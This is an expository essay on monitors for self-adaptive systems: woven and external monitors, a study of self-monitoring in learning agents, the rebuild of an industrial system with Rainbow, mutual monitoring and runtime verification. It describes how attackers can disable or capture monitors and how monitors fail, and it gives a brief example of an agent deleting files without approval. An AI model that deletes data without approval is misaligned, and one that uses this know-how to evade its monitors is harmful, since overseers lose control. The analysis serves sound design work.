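The second line selects every call to the database's `query` method in the program. `proceed()` carries out the original call, and the next line adds the time taken to a running total for the page. The programmer can write `addWait` to raise an exception when the total passes two seconds. The total is 1.9 seconds after the first call and 3.8 after the second, so the service can then abandon the other eight calls and send the customer a partial page. The monitor can also record which calls were slow, unlike a component that only times whole pages from outside.

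In the source code, this monitor is fully separate. It has its own file, the code that builds the page doesn't mention it, and a programmer can change the limit in one place. If nothing else used the file, the service would still compile without it. The complaint that built-in mechanisms are scattered and hard to modify therefore applies much less to a woven monitor than to timeouts written by hand.

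At runtime that separation is gone, because the weaver has inserted the timing instructions into the program, either when compiling it or when loading it. If the database never responds, `proceed()` never returns, so the next line doesn't run and the total doesn't change. The monitor is stuck along with the program, and only something outside that call, such as the old timeout, could detect the problem. The timing instructions also make every database call slightly slower. Andersson and colleagues note that intercepting a program this way always reduces performance, and that research on self-adaptive systems had given this loss little attention. Security engineers accept the loss when they insert security policy checks into a program, a design called an inline reference monitor.

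### A test on agents that learn

A programmer who builds a check into a web service decides what happens when the check fails, but in a neural network, training determines whether and how the network uses a monitoring signal. Xie (2026), in *Self-Monitoring Benefits from Structural Integration*, tested whether small learning agents do better when they monitor themselves, and whether the way the monitoring connects to their decisions makes a difference.

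The agents learned by reinforcement learning, gradually coming to favour actions that earned more reward. They lived on a loop 100 units long, and at each step an agent moved left, moved right or stayed still. It earned 1 point for reaching one of five food sources and lost 5 if one of two predators caught it. It also lost points for time spent in a danger zone that periodically swept across the loop. Xie also built a harder version in which self-monitoring ought to help more. In this version, the predators alternated between fast and slow phases, 30 per cent of the food was poisonous but looked the same as the rest, and the agent's observations were noisy.

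Xie added three self-monitoring modules to each agent, a neural network with three layers that updated at different speeds. The first module produced a confidence score and a measure of surprise, which was the difference between the network's internal state and the state the module had predicted a step earlier. The second predicted the internal state five steps ahead. The third produced a "felt" duration, which adjusted how much weight the agent gave to later rewards.

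In the first design, the add-on, the modules fed their outputs back into the network as extra inputs, which the agent could use or ignore. Xie trained the modules mainly through auxiliary losses, which are measures of error that training tries to reduce in addition to the error on the main task. These losses penalised wrong predictions of the network's own states. Training on them improved the predictions but did not require the agent to act on those predictions.

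Xie trained each version of the agent from 20 random seeds and scored it by food eaten per death. After 10,000 steps in the standard world, agents with the add-on averaged 0.75 and agents with no self-monitoring averaged 0.74. The add-on did not do significantly better than no self-monitoring in any test, including runs of 50,000 steps and the harder world. The same was true in a two-dimensional world, but the agents there scored below 0.06 and had barely learned anything, so that test adds little evidence.

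When Xie examined the modules, their outputs were almost constant. In one run, confidence averaged 0.47 with a standard deviation of 0.002, and surprise levelled off within about 200 steps and didn't respond when the agent died. Changing the confidence score by 0.5 had almost no effect on the agent's choice of action. Xie explains that the modules computed their outputs from the network's internal state, which already came from the agent's observations, so they gave the agent a delayed and less detailed copy of information it had. The auxiliary losses covered only surprise and self-prediction, and no loss trained the confidence score to match how well the agent was doing, so there was little reason to expect it to measure confidence.

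The second design, which Xie calls structural integration, put the outputs where decisions depended on them. Surprise now triggered the exchange of information between the three layers, which had previously happened every ten steps. The predictions of the agent's future state went directly into the policy head, the part of the network that chooses the action. Confidence controlled exploration, meaning how much training encouraged the agent to vary its actions, through the weight

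$$\lambda_e \cdot (1.5 - c)$$

where $\lambda_e$ is the usual weight on exploration and $c$ is the average confidence over the latest stretch of training. A confident agent explores less.

These are the scores in the harder world after 50,000 steps, including versions in which Xie connected only one of the signals:

| Version of the agent | Food per death (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|
| Larger network, no self-monitoring | 1.18 ± 0.40 |
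| Integrated, all three signals | 1.08 ± 0.35 |
| Integrated, self-predictions only | 1.04 ± 0.30 |
| No self-monitoring | 1.03 ± 0.32 |
| Modules trained on random targets | 0.98 ± 0.30 |
| Integrated, confidence only | 0.96 ± 0.25 |
| Integrated, surprise only | 0.94 ± 0.28 |
| Add-on | 0.90 ± 0.20 |

The integrated agents beat the add-on agents on 13 of the 20 seeds. The averages differed by 0.62 of a standard deviation (Cohen's d), a fairly large effect. However, the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06), and it was one of many comparisons. After only 10,000 steps in the same world, the integrated agents had scored 0.84, slightly below the add-on agents' 0.87.

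The advantage of integration almost disappears when it is compared with no self-monitoring (d = 0.15, p = 0.67). Xie concludes that integration mainly undoes the harm done by the add-on design. The add-on's training losses may have pushed the network toward internal states that were easy to predict rather than useful for finding food. Even the harm from the add-on is uncertain, since the gap between it and no self-monitoring was not significant either (d = 0.49, p = 0.14).

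Of the one-signal versions, the one that connected only the self-predictions came closest to the full design, which suggests that the self-predictions contributed most. But that connection also doubled the size of the policy head's input and gave it a weighted mixture of the states of all three layers. The agents may have benefited from the extra input rather than from self-knowledge. The larger network's result is consistent with this explanation. It had about as many parameters as the integrated agents but no self-monitoring, and it got the highest average score, though not significantly higher than theirs. Xie suggests separating the two explanations by feeding the policy head an input of the same size made of random numbers, but did not run that test.

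Xie measured the flat outputs in the add-on agents. If confidence also stayed around 0.47 in the integrated agents, the formula would have multiplied the exploration weight by about 1.03 throughout, and the agents would have explored almost as they would have without the signal. Putting a signal on the decision path affects behavior only if the signal varies, and the effect is useful only if the signal varies with something that matters.

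So Xie's advice to put self-monitoring on the decision pathway, not beside it, is plausible but has weak support from these agents. It is also advice about how to arrange a built-in monitor. Even Xie's "add-on" was part of the same network as the agent. It computed its outputs from the agent's internal states, was trained along with the agent, and had no authority over its actions. An external monitor could differ in all these ways. In the harder world, for example, it might have a list of the poisonous food and block the agent from eating it. Xie didn't test a monitor of that kind, and rearranging the modules could not have supplied the list, because poisonous and safe food looked the same to the whole network.

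## The case for combining outside and built-in monitors

The monitor built into the web service could abandon a slow page after 3.8 seconds, but it could not start another server. Rainbow, the outside monitor, could do that but reacted more slowly. A company can use both, with checks inside the service to keep any one customer from waiting too long and a slower loop outside to compare the server groups and change their size. AI companies similarly put some safeguards in the model and others around it.

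On this view, the designer lists the things that can go wrong and assigns each one to a built-in or outside monitor, depending on which can get the necessary information in time. Fast, local checks are usually built in, while an outside monitor handles slower checks on the whole system.

Weyns and colleagues designed a system along these lines in 2008. They call self-management endogenous when the components handle adaptation among themselves, and exogenous when an added control loop handles it. They note that real designs tend to mix the two, though people often treat them as opposite extremes.

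### Traffic cameras that regroup and recover

The system monitors traffic jams with cameras spaced evenly along a motorway. Each camera has its own computer and network connection, and can detect a jam within its own view. The system has no control centre, because one could become a bottleneck. But a jam often extends across several cameras' views, so the cameras have to combine their data before they report the jam to users such as traffic-light controllers.

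Suppose an accident causes a jam that cameras 4 and 5 both see. Their software forms a group, and one camera becomes its master, which manages the membership. The queue then grows back into the view of camera 3, which has been the master of a group of one. The software on the two masters detects that the groups should merge, negotiates the merger and holds a vote on which master will manage the new group. The cameras then switch to their new roles. Later, cameras 4 and 5 leave the group when the road clears in front of them, and camera 2 joins when the queue reaches it. This regrouping is the endogenous part of the design, and it handles changes in the traffic without outside direction.

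It can't handle the loss of a camera. If camera 4 becomes unreachable, the other cameras' records still list it as a member with a role in the group. If it was the master, no camera manages the membership anymore. Weyns and colleagues therefore added the exogenous part, a self-healing subsystem on every camera, like the one in Andersson and colleagues' example. It treats another camera as failed when that camera's regular "alive" signals stop.

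If the broken camera was an ordinary member of its group, the subsystem on the master deletes the failed camera's roles from the records, and the group carries on without it. If it was the master, the subsystems on the surviving cameras dissolve the group and make each camera the master of its own group of one. The original software then merges these groups again according to the traffic, as it normally does. The system can't monitor the stretch of road in front of the broken camera, but the rest of it works.

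Neither part could do this alone. The regrouping software depends on records that become wrong when a camera fails, and it can't detect the failure. The healing subsystem can correct the records, but it has no rules about traffic, so it couldn't decide which cameras belong together. Weyns and colleagues considered extending the regrouping software to handle failures too, but decided this would make the system harder to understand, manage and adapt.

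The healing subsystem is only partly external. It has its own code, but it runs on the camera's computer and uses the camera's communication service, so it fails when the camera fails. The design still works because the copies on the other cameras survive. Adding the subsystem was also "invasive" because it required special interfaces and detailed knowledge of the original software.

The subsystem covers only silent failures, in which a camera stops without sending corrupt messages. It would treat a camera that misreported the traffic as healthy if the camera kept sending alive signals. The design also assumes that the network always works, so a network fault could make working cameras appear to have failed. Weyns and colleagues had applied the approach only to traffic monitoring and made no claims about how widely it would work.

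### Loops that adapt other loops

A fixed monitor may also stop being useful when the system or its goals change. Villegas, Tamura and colleagues (2012), in *DYNAMICO*, give an example based on a case study with IBM in Canada. An online shop has a service that processes purchase orders, and its contract sets a target for efficiency, measured as

$$TB = \frac{\text{time spent processing the order}}{\text{total time until the service responds}}$$

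The target is at least 0.9, so an order that takes one second in total may spend no more than a tenth of a second waiting.

Suppose the adaptation loop replaces the order service with several services on different machines to increase capacity. The existing software probe measures only the old service, so nothing detects orders waiting in the new ones until a programmer adds probes. Then suppose the shop and its customer renegotiate the contract and add targets for the number of orders processed. One target applies while a special offer on a social network has up to 200,000 likes, and another applies on Black Friday and during the Christmas season. The monitor has no probe that counts likes and no rule that checks the date.

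DYNAMICO handles this with three feedback loops. An objectives loop manages the targets, an adaptation loop changes the shop to meet them, and a monitoring loop manages the probes and the conditions the monitor checks. When the contract changes, the objectives loop sends the new requirements to the other two, and the monitoring loop installs a probe for likes. The monitoring loop also takes readings from the shop and warns the adaptation loop of likely problems. If an offer is approaching 200,000 likes, for instance, the adaptation loop can add capacity before the orders arrive.

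The monitoring loop can also report to the objectives loop that the targets no longer suit the conditions. This is useful when the targets are out of date, but it also means that a system that misses a target could adopt an easier one. Villegas and colleagues allow such changes to be fully automatic in some cases and involve a person when the contract has to change. A monitor meant to protect people from the system would need much tighter limits on changing targets.

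DYNAMICO is a reference model, so designers can leave out any loop they don't need. In the shop example, the targets and probes change, but the adaptation strategy stays the same.

The parts of a loop can also break. In *HAFLoop*, Zavala, Franch and colleagues (2020) present an architecture in which software can change the settings of a loop's elements or rearrange them while the loop runs, so the loop can respond to a fault in its own analyse step, for example. They built it as a framework for Java programs, tested it on self-driving vehicles and networks of connected devices, and reported that it improved the loops' availability and operation.

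### Dividing the work among many loops

Large systems may need many loops at once. *On Patterns for Decentralized Control in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Weyns, Schmerl and colleagues, 2012) describes five ways to divide the MAPE steps among them, each of which requires a different amount of coordination.

| Pattern | Division of the work | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinated control | Every loop performs all four steps, and each step coordinates with the same step in other loops | Agreement can take many messages and a lot of time, and changes may be inconsistent |
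| Information sharing | Loops share readings, but each one analyses, plans and acts alone | Few messages, but local decisions may conflict |
| Master/slave | Local parts monitor and execute, and one central part analyses and plans | Readings and commands all pass through the centre, which can become a bottleneck or a single point of failure |
| Regional planning | Local parts monitor, analyse and execute, with one planner for each region | Planners have to negotiate, and their plans must be very detailed because the execute steps can't coordinate with each other |
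| Hierarchical control | Complete loops manage other complete loops | Designers may struggle to divide the goals among levels, and many levels become very complex |

Rainbow follows the master/slave pattern, since its probes and effectors are spread across the machines but one program makes the decisions. Central control makes it easier to find the best arrangement for the whole system. The cameras' healing subsystems follow the information sharing pattern. They exchange alive signals, but each decides independently how to respond when a signal stops.

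Designers sometimes have little choice but to make loops coordinate as equals. If several companies own the data centres in a network, for example, none of them may have the authority to reconfigure the others' machines. In one system that Weyns and colleagues describe, every loop had to interact explicitly with every other, and the resulting traffic limited how large the system could grow. A later design instead used a gossip protocol, in which machines pass information from one to another, and each loop adapted locally.

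Weyns and colleagues write that hierarchical control also requires each loop to act on a longer time scale than the loops below it. Suppose a lower loop starts a server when customers' waiting time exceeds a limit, and a higher loop adjusts that limit. If a server takes a minute to start and the higher loop checks every ten seconds, the higher loop will find customers still waiting and tighten the limit several times before the new server can help. The lower loop will then start far more servers than the service needs.

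### What monitors the monitor

Adding loops above other loops leads to a regress. If complex software needs a monitor because it can fail, a complex monitor needs one for the same reason, and so on. VIGIL's diagnostic tool, for example, crashed during its own test.

One answer is to stop at a monitor simple enough to verify, such as a fixed cap on the number of servers. Another is to stop at a human. In IBM's design for autonomic computing, as Weyns and colleagues describe it, managers manage other managers, and a manual manager at the top takes policies from users and passes them down. A person can notice that a policy is bad, which the layers below were not built to do. But people react too slowly to catch most faults in running software. If they also get all their information through the managers below, they may be unable to tell when one of those managers is reporting false readings.

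A third answer is to let monitors watch each other. Kennedy and Sloman, in *Autonomous Recovery from Hostile Code Insertion using Distributed Reflection*, propose a system whose components, including the monitors, observe and protect each other. Kennedy (2008), in *Distributed Meta-Management for Self-Protection and Self-Explanation*, explains that a monitor at the top of a hierarchy can't check its own operation independently, so an attacker who alters its failure-detection code can disable the system's protection. With two monitors, each can watch the other while both watch the base system, so every component is watched without adding a further layer.

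Kennedy had tested this arrangement in a simulated world called Treasure, where a vehicle collects treasure, avoids ditches and recharges its energy supply. The treasure gradually loses value, and if the total falls below a minimum, the system "dies". Kennedy injected faults that, for example, stopped the vehicle from detecting a nearby ditch or damaged the components meant to catch such failures.

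The software consists of rules, each with a condition and an action, and records which rules have recently run. A monitor compares this record with learned patterns of normal activity. It flags a set of rules as failed only if the pattern is unusual and the vehicle's situation has also worsened unexpectedly. It then replaces the faulty rules with a trusted backup.

To repair each other, the monitors also have to learn what a working monitor looks like. Kennedy did this in three phases:

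1. In a protected environment, both monitors learn how the base system normally behaves.
2. Attacks begin, but only on the base system. A repairs it while B records which of A's rules run, and then they swap.
3. Attacks can hit anything. If A stops behaving as it did in the second phase, B repairs it, and A can do the same for B.

The method assumes that a monitor's rules run in much the same way whether it is repairing another monitor or the base system. Kennedy makes this plausible by using the same code for both jobs. The monitors must also run at the same time. If they took turns, a fault in the base system could prevent it from handing over control, and then no monitor would run.

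Kennedy reports that the system detected and replaced faulty components, and that the training method also worked with three monitors. This shows that mutual monitoring is possible in a small artificial world. Kennedy thought extending the training to large real systems remained a significant challenge.

Some of the requirements are hard to meet. The training phase has to be free of attacks, or the monitors may learn to treat an intruder's activity as normal. The backups have to be trustworthy, because a monitor that installs a corrupted backup harms the system it is meant to protect. Mutual monitoring therefore only partly ends the regress, and the designer has to protect some things, such as the training phase and the backups, by other means.

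The monitors also need different models of the base system. Kennedy points out that if B uses the same knowledge and methods as A, they provide no grounds for questioning A's conclusions. One monitor might track which rules run, for example, while the other tracks how the contents of memory change. But this requirement conflicts with reusing code, which makes it easier for the monitors to learn each other's normal behaviour but also means they share bugs. The same would apply to two copies of one language model.

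Disagreement between monitors is harder to handle than a crash. Suppose A reports a fault in one step of the base system's reasoning, while B reports that this step is fine and A is faulty. A may also be reporting that B is faulty. With only two monitors, there is no majority. Kennedy suggests that the first monitor to reach a decision could block the others until its repair has made some progress, so that they don't immediately reverse each other's decisions. This rule is dangerous if an attacker controls one of the monitors, because that monitor can block the others just by acting first. Kennedy turns to majority voting for hostile conditions, but voting protects the system only while most monitors are sound. It also makes each monitor more complicated, so the others have more behaviour to learn before they can tell when it has failed.

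### When loops undo each other's changes

Loops can also conflict when none is faulty. Suppose the web service has three servers, each busy 75 per cent of the time, and customers wait 2.4 seconds for a page. A performance loop starts a server whenever the wait exceeds two seconds. With four servers the wait drops to 1.5 seconds, but each server is busy only about 56 per cent of the time. A cost loop removes a server whenever the servers are busy less than 60 per cent of the time. The service returns to three servers and a wait of 2.4 seconds, so the performance loop starts another, and the cycle repeats for as long as the traffic stays the same.

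Weyns and colleagues call this perpetual adaptation and warn that it wastes resources and can make a system less stable and less available. This problem is a serious objection to combining monitors, because it appears only when the loops run together, and each loop can pass every test on its own.

The usual reply is to coordinate the loops. Cheng, Huang and colleagues proposed a shared architecture, focusing on modules that configure a system and modules that heal it. *Model-Driven Engineering of Adaptation Engines for Self-Adaptive Software* (Vogel and Giese, 2013) reviews several other methods, such as allowing only one loop to be active at a time or having a separate controller choose which loop may act. In Vogel and Giese's own language, engineers can run a repair loop before an optimisation loop, so that the system doesn't try to tune a broken arrangement.

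Taking turns prevents two loops from changing the same thing at once, but it wouldn't help the web service, whose loops already take turns. No number of servers satisfies both of their rules at this level of traffic, so one rule has to give way. The company could let the cost loop remove a server only if the predicted wait stays under two seconds, or it could replace both rules with a utility function, the kind of single score that Garlan and colleagues suggested. Vogel and Giese describe a team that used utility functions to reconcile energy use with performance and found its solution by trial and error. Someone at the company, not a monitor, has to decide how much extra waiting is acceptable to save the price of a server.

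## Does separation make software easier to build and change?

Garlan and colleagues expected an external layer to take less work to build and be easier to change than built-in mechanisms. Few studies have tested this by having people build or change similar systems in both styles and comparing the hours spent and mistakes made. One group ran a controlled experiment with students, and another removed the built-in adaptation from a commercial product and rebuilt it as an external layer.

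### An experiment with 24 students

*Do external feedback loops improve the design of self-adaptive systems?* (Weyns, Iftikhar and Söderlund, 2013) reports a controlled experiment with 24 master's students, which compared designs using external feedback loops with designs using internal mechanisms. The external loops reduced control-flow complexity, which grows with the number of branches and loops a reader has to follow. They also reduced fault density, the number of faults relative to the size of the code, and the students were more productive with them. But Weyns and colleagues found no evidence that external loops reduced activity complexity, which concerns how many separate activities a design contains.

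The web service example suggests why these results might occur together. A timeout around each of ten database calls adds ten places where the program can take a different path, and a programmer who changes the page must keep all ten in mind. An external loop that times the whole page needs only one comparison with a limit. It still has to measure the time, choose a response and carry it out, so there may be as many steps as before, arranged more simply.

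An experiment with 24 people can easily miss a moderate difference, so the result for activity complexity does not rule one out. Fault density is also an awkward measure here, because an external design may need extra code to connect its two parts, and extra code lowers the density without removing any faults. For example, six faults amount to 20 per thousand lines in a 300-line program but 15 per thousand in a 400-line program.

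Most controlled experiments with people in software engineering rely on students, and Romano, Sferratore and Scanniello (2025) note in *Further Evidence on a Controversial Topic about Human-Based Experiments* that this raises doubts about whether the results apply to industry. It is unclear whether experiments with students overstate or understate the advantage of external loops. Experienced programmers might write a tidy built-in mechanism where students would write a tangled one, which would shrink the advantage. But the advantage might grow in industry, where programs are much larger and the person who changes a rule often didn't write it.

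### Taking the adaptation out of a commercial product

In *Incorporating Architecture-Based Self-Adaptation into an Adaptive Industrial Software System*, Cámara, Correia and colleagues (2015) worked on the Data Acquisition and Control Service (DCAS), a Critical Software product that had been in commercial use for more than five years. DCAS collects readings from wind towers, solar panels and other devices at renewable-energy plants. In earlier trials of Rainbow, designers had added adaptation from scratch, according to the project's first report, *Evolving an Adaptive Industrial Software System to Use Architecture-Based Self-Adaptation*. DCAS already adapted itself, so the researchers could compare an external layer with a built-in mechanism that a company relied on.

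DCAS requests data from each device at a set interval. Small processes called pollers take the requests from a queue, send them, and wait until the device responds or a timeout expires. A poller can't do anything else while it waits. Devices of the same type share a queue, so a few slow devices can delay the readings from many healthy ones.

The original program had two ways of coping with this. The first, called scale-up, checked the length of the queue. If the queue kept growing, DCAS started another poller, and if it stayed empty, DCAS stopped one. The second, rescheduling, polled slow devices less often by adding a delay to the normal interval:

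$$\text{interval in use} = \text{configured interval} + \text{added delay}$$

If a device took longer to answer than the current interval on enough consecutive checks, DCAS lengthened the interval by one step. For example, if the configured interval were one second, each step half a second, and the device's response time 2.2 seconds, DCAS would lengthen the interval to 1.5, then 2, then 2.5 seconds, which would give the device enough time to answer. After enough consecutive timely answers, DCAS shortened the interval again.

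Each mechanism had its own feedback loop in a different part of the program. Scale-up took 93 lines of code in two classes, and rescheduling took 115 lines in six. In a third operation, scale-out, staff added another machine by hand.

Three developers at the University of Coimbra, who had never used Rainbow or DCAS, removed the two loops and rebuilt them in Rainbow. Their inexperience makes the results more credible, because some of the study's authors had created Rainbow, and in its earlier trials members of the team behind the framework had done the development themselves. The developers later used Rainbow to automate scale-out too. Their hours, grouped by type of work, were as follows:

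| Work | Rebuilding the two loops | Adding scale-out |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and removing the built-in adaptation | 40 | 0 |
| Building software probes and effectors inside DCAS | 80 | 3 |
| Server linking DCAS to Rainbow, and configuration | 25 | 4 |
| Modelling the architecture | 20 | 2 |
| Software probes, gauges and effectors on Rainbow's side | 34 | 23 |
| Writing the adaptation rules | 35 | 15 |
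| Configuring Rainbow | 2 | 10 |
| **Total** | **236** | **57** |

The first three rows cover work on DCAS itself, which took 145 of the 236 hours spent rebuilding the loops. Customising Rainbow took the other 91. An earlier trial on a news website took 92 hours, but a trial on a talk-show service took only 34, possibly because Rainbow just reported problems to a person in that trial.

Writing the rules took 35 hours, about 15 per cent of the total. Most of the effort went into making DCAS measurable and controllable from outside. Unlike the systems in the earlier trials, DCAS had no public interface for operations such as reading its queue lengths or starting a poller, so the developers had to rework several parts of its code. They also embedded a small server in it so that Rainbow could get readings and send commands.

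An external layer can't always manage a program whose source code is unavailable. Cámara and colleagues list managing such programs among the advantages that proponents claim, but one lesson from their own project is that developers need the source code if the old system has no interface for measurement and control. A company that bought its web application without the source could start more servers, but it couldn't make the application leave a slow advertisement off the page unless the supplier had provided a command for that. Cámara and colleagues add that a team fitting a different framework to a simplified cash-machine system also found changing the original program to be among the hardest steps.

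### How much easier the rules were to change

In the rebuilt version, the adaptation rules took 145 lines in one place, compared with 208 lines in the original classes. The 145 lines exclude the architectural model, software probes, gauges, effectors and linking server, so the external version as a whole was probably larger. Cámara and colleagues put little weight on the difference in size. They cared more that a developer could find all the rules together, edit them and restart the system, whereas changing the original rules meant editing several classes, then recompiling and redeploying DCAS.

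The researchers report that revising the rules in Rainbow took them minutes, whereas tuning the original took about two person-days each time Critical Software installed it at a new location. These figures are for different jobs, because the researchers were revising rules on a test system, while the two-day figure is Critical Software's account of tuning at a customer's site, where engineers may also have had to find out how the local devices behaved. One test run of the new rules lasted 40 minutes, so the researchers' figure presumably covers editing the rules but not testing them.

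If we generously assume that the external layer saves the full two days at every new site, or 16 hours at eight hours a day, it recovers the initial 236 hours after about 15 installations. Critical Software had deployed the energy-management platform that DCAS supports in more than 15 countries, so the effort could make sense for this product. It would make much less sense for a program that a company installs once and rarely adjusts.

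The rebuild also changed several things at once, so it's hard to tell how much of the saving came from having an external monitor. The rules moved to one place, into a language designed for writing them, and into a separate program. The first two changes could explain most of the saving in editing time. Critical Software might have gathered its 208 lines into one module inside DCAS that read its limits and delays from a settings file. Its engineers could then have adjusted those values without recompiling, with the monitor still built in. The study didn't include such a version.

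### The load test

The researchers also tested whether the external version worked better. They ran DCAS for 40 minutes with 100 simulated streams of readings, each of which it was supposed to poll once a second. After ten normal minutes, they added a two-second delay to the responses of 25 streams. They removed the delay ten minutes later and ran the last twenty minutes normally.

The first external version copied the original rules as closely as possible, and it recovered no better than the original. In both versions, throughput (the number of requests stored in the database each second) dropped when the slowdown began and stayed low until the slowdown ended. The copy overshot slightly less when starting pollers, because Rainbow checked the system more often.

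The researchers then rewrote the rule for adding pollers. In the copy, Rainbow added a poller, waited five seconds, and checked the queue before adding another. It stopped adding pollers once they outnumbered the slow streams. The new rule shortened the wait and allowed up to two pollers for each slow stream. Throughput still fell at first, from its normal range of 200–250 requests per second to below 50, but it was back to normal 800 seconds into the test, 200 seconds after the slowdown began. The original did not recover until the researchers removed the delay at 1,200 seconds.

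A rough calculation suggests why the higher limit helped. If each of the 25 slow streams gets one request a second, and each request occupies a poller for two seconds, the number of pollers busy with slow streams alone is

$$25 \times 1 \times 2 = 50$$

A limit of about 25 pollers is half of what these requests need, while two pollers per slow stream gives exactly 50. Rescheduling should reduce the need by polling the slow streams less often, but in the test it didn't reduce it enough to restore throughput under the original rules.

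So the external layer made the improvement easier to make, but it did not itself improve performance. Somebody had to work out that using more pollers and starting them sooner would help. The same two changes might have helped the original program, but the researchers did not try them there. The drawback was having to run more pollers, which Cámara and colleagues considered acceptable because throughput was the system's main priority.

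They do identify one way the original structure made good rules harder to write. Its programmers had followed the usual object-oriented practice of hiding each component's data from the others. This kept the program tidy, but it meant that each loop could easily use only its own component's information. Scale-up therefore relied on queue growth as an indirect sign of poor throughput. Queue growth can mislead because DCAS discards new requests when a queue is full, and a full queue can't grow. A rule that waits for growth might then add no pollers while the service is losing requests. Rainbow's rule uses throughput directly, adding a poller if throughput is too low and the queue isn't shrinking. A programmer could have passed the throughput figure to the built-in loop, but only by giving it access to data outside its own component.

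### Adding a second machine

Scaling out to more machines provides better evidence for an external layer. When one machine could no longer keep up, the original DCAS logged a message. A staff member then had to decide which devices each machine should handle, edit their entries in the database, restart the machines that had received new devices, and start the additional machine.

DCAS's developers had considered automating scale-out inside the program but decided it was too hard. They had designed DCAS to run on a single machine, and each copy had no information about the others. The change would have required major restructuring and a way to coordinate decisions among the copies. Rainbow could monitor all the copies and make those decisions centrally.

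With Rainbow in place, the Coimbra developers added scale-out in 57 hours, about a quarter of the time they had needed for the first two mechanisms. Some of that reduction must have come from experience, since they had spent part of the earlier hours learning both systems. But they also reused the linking server and several effectors, and needed only seven hours of further work on DCAS itself.

To test the result, the researchers started with 50 streams on one machine and activated another 50 after 800 seconds. Rainbow assigned the new streams to a second machine and started it, and throughput rose. Tidying the code inside a single copy of DCAS would not have achieved this, because that copy would still have had no information about the other machine. However, the comparison of effort is incomplete because nobody built the internal version. The only evidence of the effort it would have taken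 is the original developers' judgement that it was not worth attempting.

Developers had to settle Rainbow's software probes and effectors before the system started, and Rainbow could not rearrange them while running. It could assign new devices to a machine, but this limit kept it from moving some of the existing devices to another machine to balance the load. Cámara and colleagues also left some decisions inside DCAS, such as the details of how rescheduling reorders the devices, because managing them from outside would have added complexity or slowed the system down.

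### Two parts to maintain

A self-adaptive system is more complex than an ordinary one because it also contains a feedback loop (Raibulet, Fontana and Carettoni, 2021, *Internal Software Quality Evaluation of Self-adaptive Systems Using Metrics, Patterns, and Smells*). Moving the loop outside the base system doesn't remove it, and someone then has to maintain the connection between the two parts.

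In the rebuilt DCAS, this connection required code in many parts of the program. The linking server couldn't get queue lengths or the number of active pollers directly, so the developers added code wherever those values changed. If a programmer later redesigned the queue and forgot about this code, Rainbow might keep using an old value. People who maintain DCAS would need to know something about Rainbow, even if they never touched its rules. Rainbow's main program also ran on an additional machine in the tests.

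Cámara and colleagues argue that the initial effort is worthwhile because maintenance usually accounts for most of the work on software. That is a reasonable expectation, but the study covers only the first few changes to the rebuilt DCAS, which was a prototype. A fair test of maintainability would follow both versions through several years of changes to devices, customers and staff.

Earlier research provides little other evidence. *Claims and Supporting Evidence for Self-Adaptive Systems*, by Weyns, Iftikhar and colleagues, reviewed 96 papers from a leading series of meetings on self-adaptive software, held between 2006 and 2011, and from a related book. The managing part was strictly separate from the managed part in 70 per cent of the papers and at least partly interwoven with it in the rest. The evidence came from simple examples in 51 per cent of the papers and from discussion alone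 in the rest. None of the papers had industrial evidence, two-thirds reported no limitations, and only two provided everything another team would need to repeat the work.

The review covers claims about self-adaptation in general and doesn't compare the results of separate and interwoven designs. Weyns and colleagues also suggest that the evaluation may be thin partly because the meetings were only workshops until 2010.

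The review contains some evidence about how hard such systems are to build. When the papers discussed qualities of the finished software, such as flexibility, reliability and performance, 85 per cent of the effects they reported were improvements. They rarely discussed other concerns, such as complexity, engineering effort and budget, but when they did, 70 per cent of the reported effects were negative. Five papers found that the architectural model might not match the actual program, and three found that developers had to build or prepare the base system specially before it could adapt. The Coimbra team spent its 145 hours inside DCAS on preparation of this kind.

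## What a monitor can detect, and what it can stop in time

Before Rainbow could manage DCAS, the Coimbra developers had to let it read queue lengths and start pollers. Any monitor needs both kinds of access. It can check only the events it receives, and it can prevent only those it can still influence after it produces a verdict. These limits apply to both built-in and external monitors, although the two often receive different events at different times.

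### Checking a trace against a rule

The most exact form of monitoring is runtime verification. An engineer writes a rule in a formal language, and a tool generates a monitor from it. While the system runs, the monitor checks the trace, the recorded sequence of events, against the rule. Ferrando (2025), in *Watchdogs and Oracles*, contrasts this with methods that prove a system correct before it runs. Those methods usually assume a complete and accurate model of the system, which nobody has for a large neural network. A runtime monitor can treat the network as a black box and check only its outputs, but its verdict applies only to the run it has observed.

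After each event, the monitor gives one of three verdicts. "Satisfied" means the rule will hold however the run continues, "violated" means no later event can undo the breach, and "not yet known" means the outcome still depends on later events.

Take an agent that a user has asked to free some disk space, and the rule "no deletion before approval". In temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events, the rule is

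$$(\neg\,\text{delete})\ \mathsf{W}\ \text{approve}$$

where $\neg$ means "not" and $\mathsf{W}$ means "unless and until". A different rule, "every request is eventually answered", is

$$\mathsf{G}\,(\text{request} \rightarrow \mathsf{F}\,\text{answer})$$

where $\mathsf{G}$ means "always" and $\mathsf{F}$ means "at some later point". On a short trace, the monitors for these rules give the following verdicts:

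| Event | No deletion before approval | Every request is eventually answered |
|---|---|---|
| User asks for more disk space | Not yet known | Not yet known |
| Agent lists the files | Not yet known | Not yet known |
| Agent proposes deleting old logs | Not yet known | Not yet known |
| User approves | Satisfied | Not yet known |
| Agent deletes the logs | Satisfied | Not yet known |
| Agent reports that it has finished | Satisfied | Not yet known |

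If the agent had deleted the logs without asking, the monitor for the deletion rule would have reported a violation at that event. The rule is a safety property, a requirement that something bad never happens, so any violation can be detected after finitely many steps. The rule is weaker than it looks, because one approval permits every later deletion. An engineer could require a separate approval for each deletion, but then the monitor could never report "satisfied" while the agent was running, because the next deletion might break the rule.

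No finite trace can violate the rule that every request is eventually answered, because the answer may still come. Nor can a finite trace guarantee that the rule will hold, because the user may later make a request that the agent never answers. The usual remedy is to set a deadline. "Every request is answered within ten steps" is a safety property, and a monitor can report a violation as soon as the tenth step passes without an answer. However, it will also report a violation when the agent would have answered on the twelfth step.

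### Which rules a monitor can enforce

Detecting a violation is easier than preventing one. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), asked which rules a monitor can enforce if it can only halt a program that is about to break them. He describes such a monitor as an automaton, a set of states with permitted moves between them. The monitor checks each step before the program takes it, and halts the program if the current state has no permitted move for that step. One of his examples forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. The automaton starts in a state that permits everything, and reading a file moves it to a state with no permitted move for sending. The same rule could stop an AI agent from emailing private documents it had just opened, but it would also stop every harmless email after the agent read its first file.

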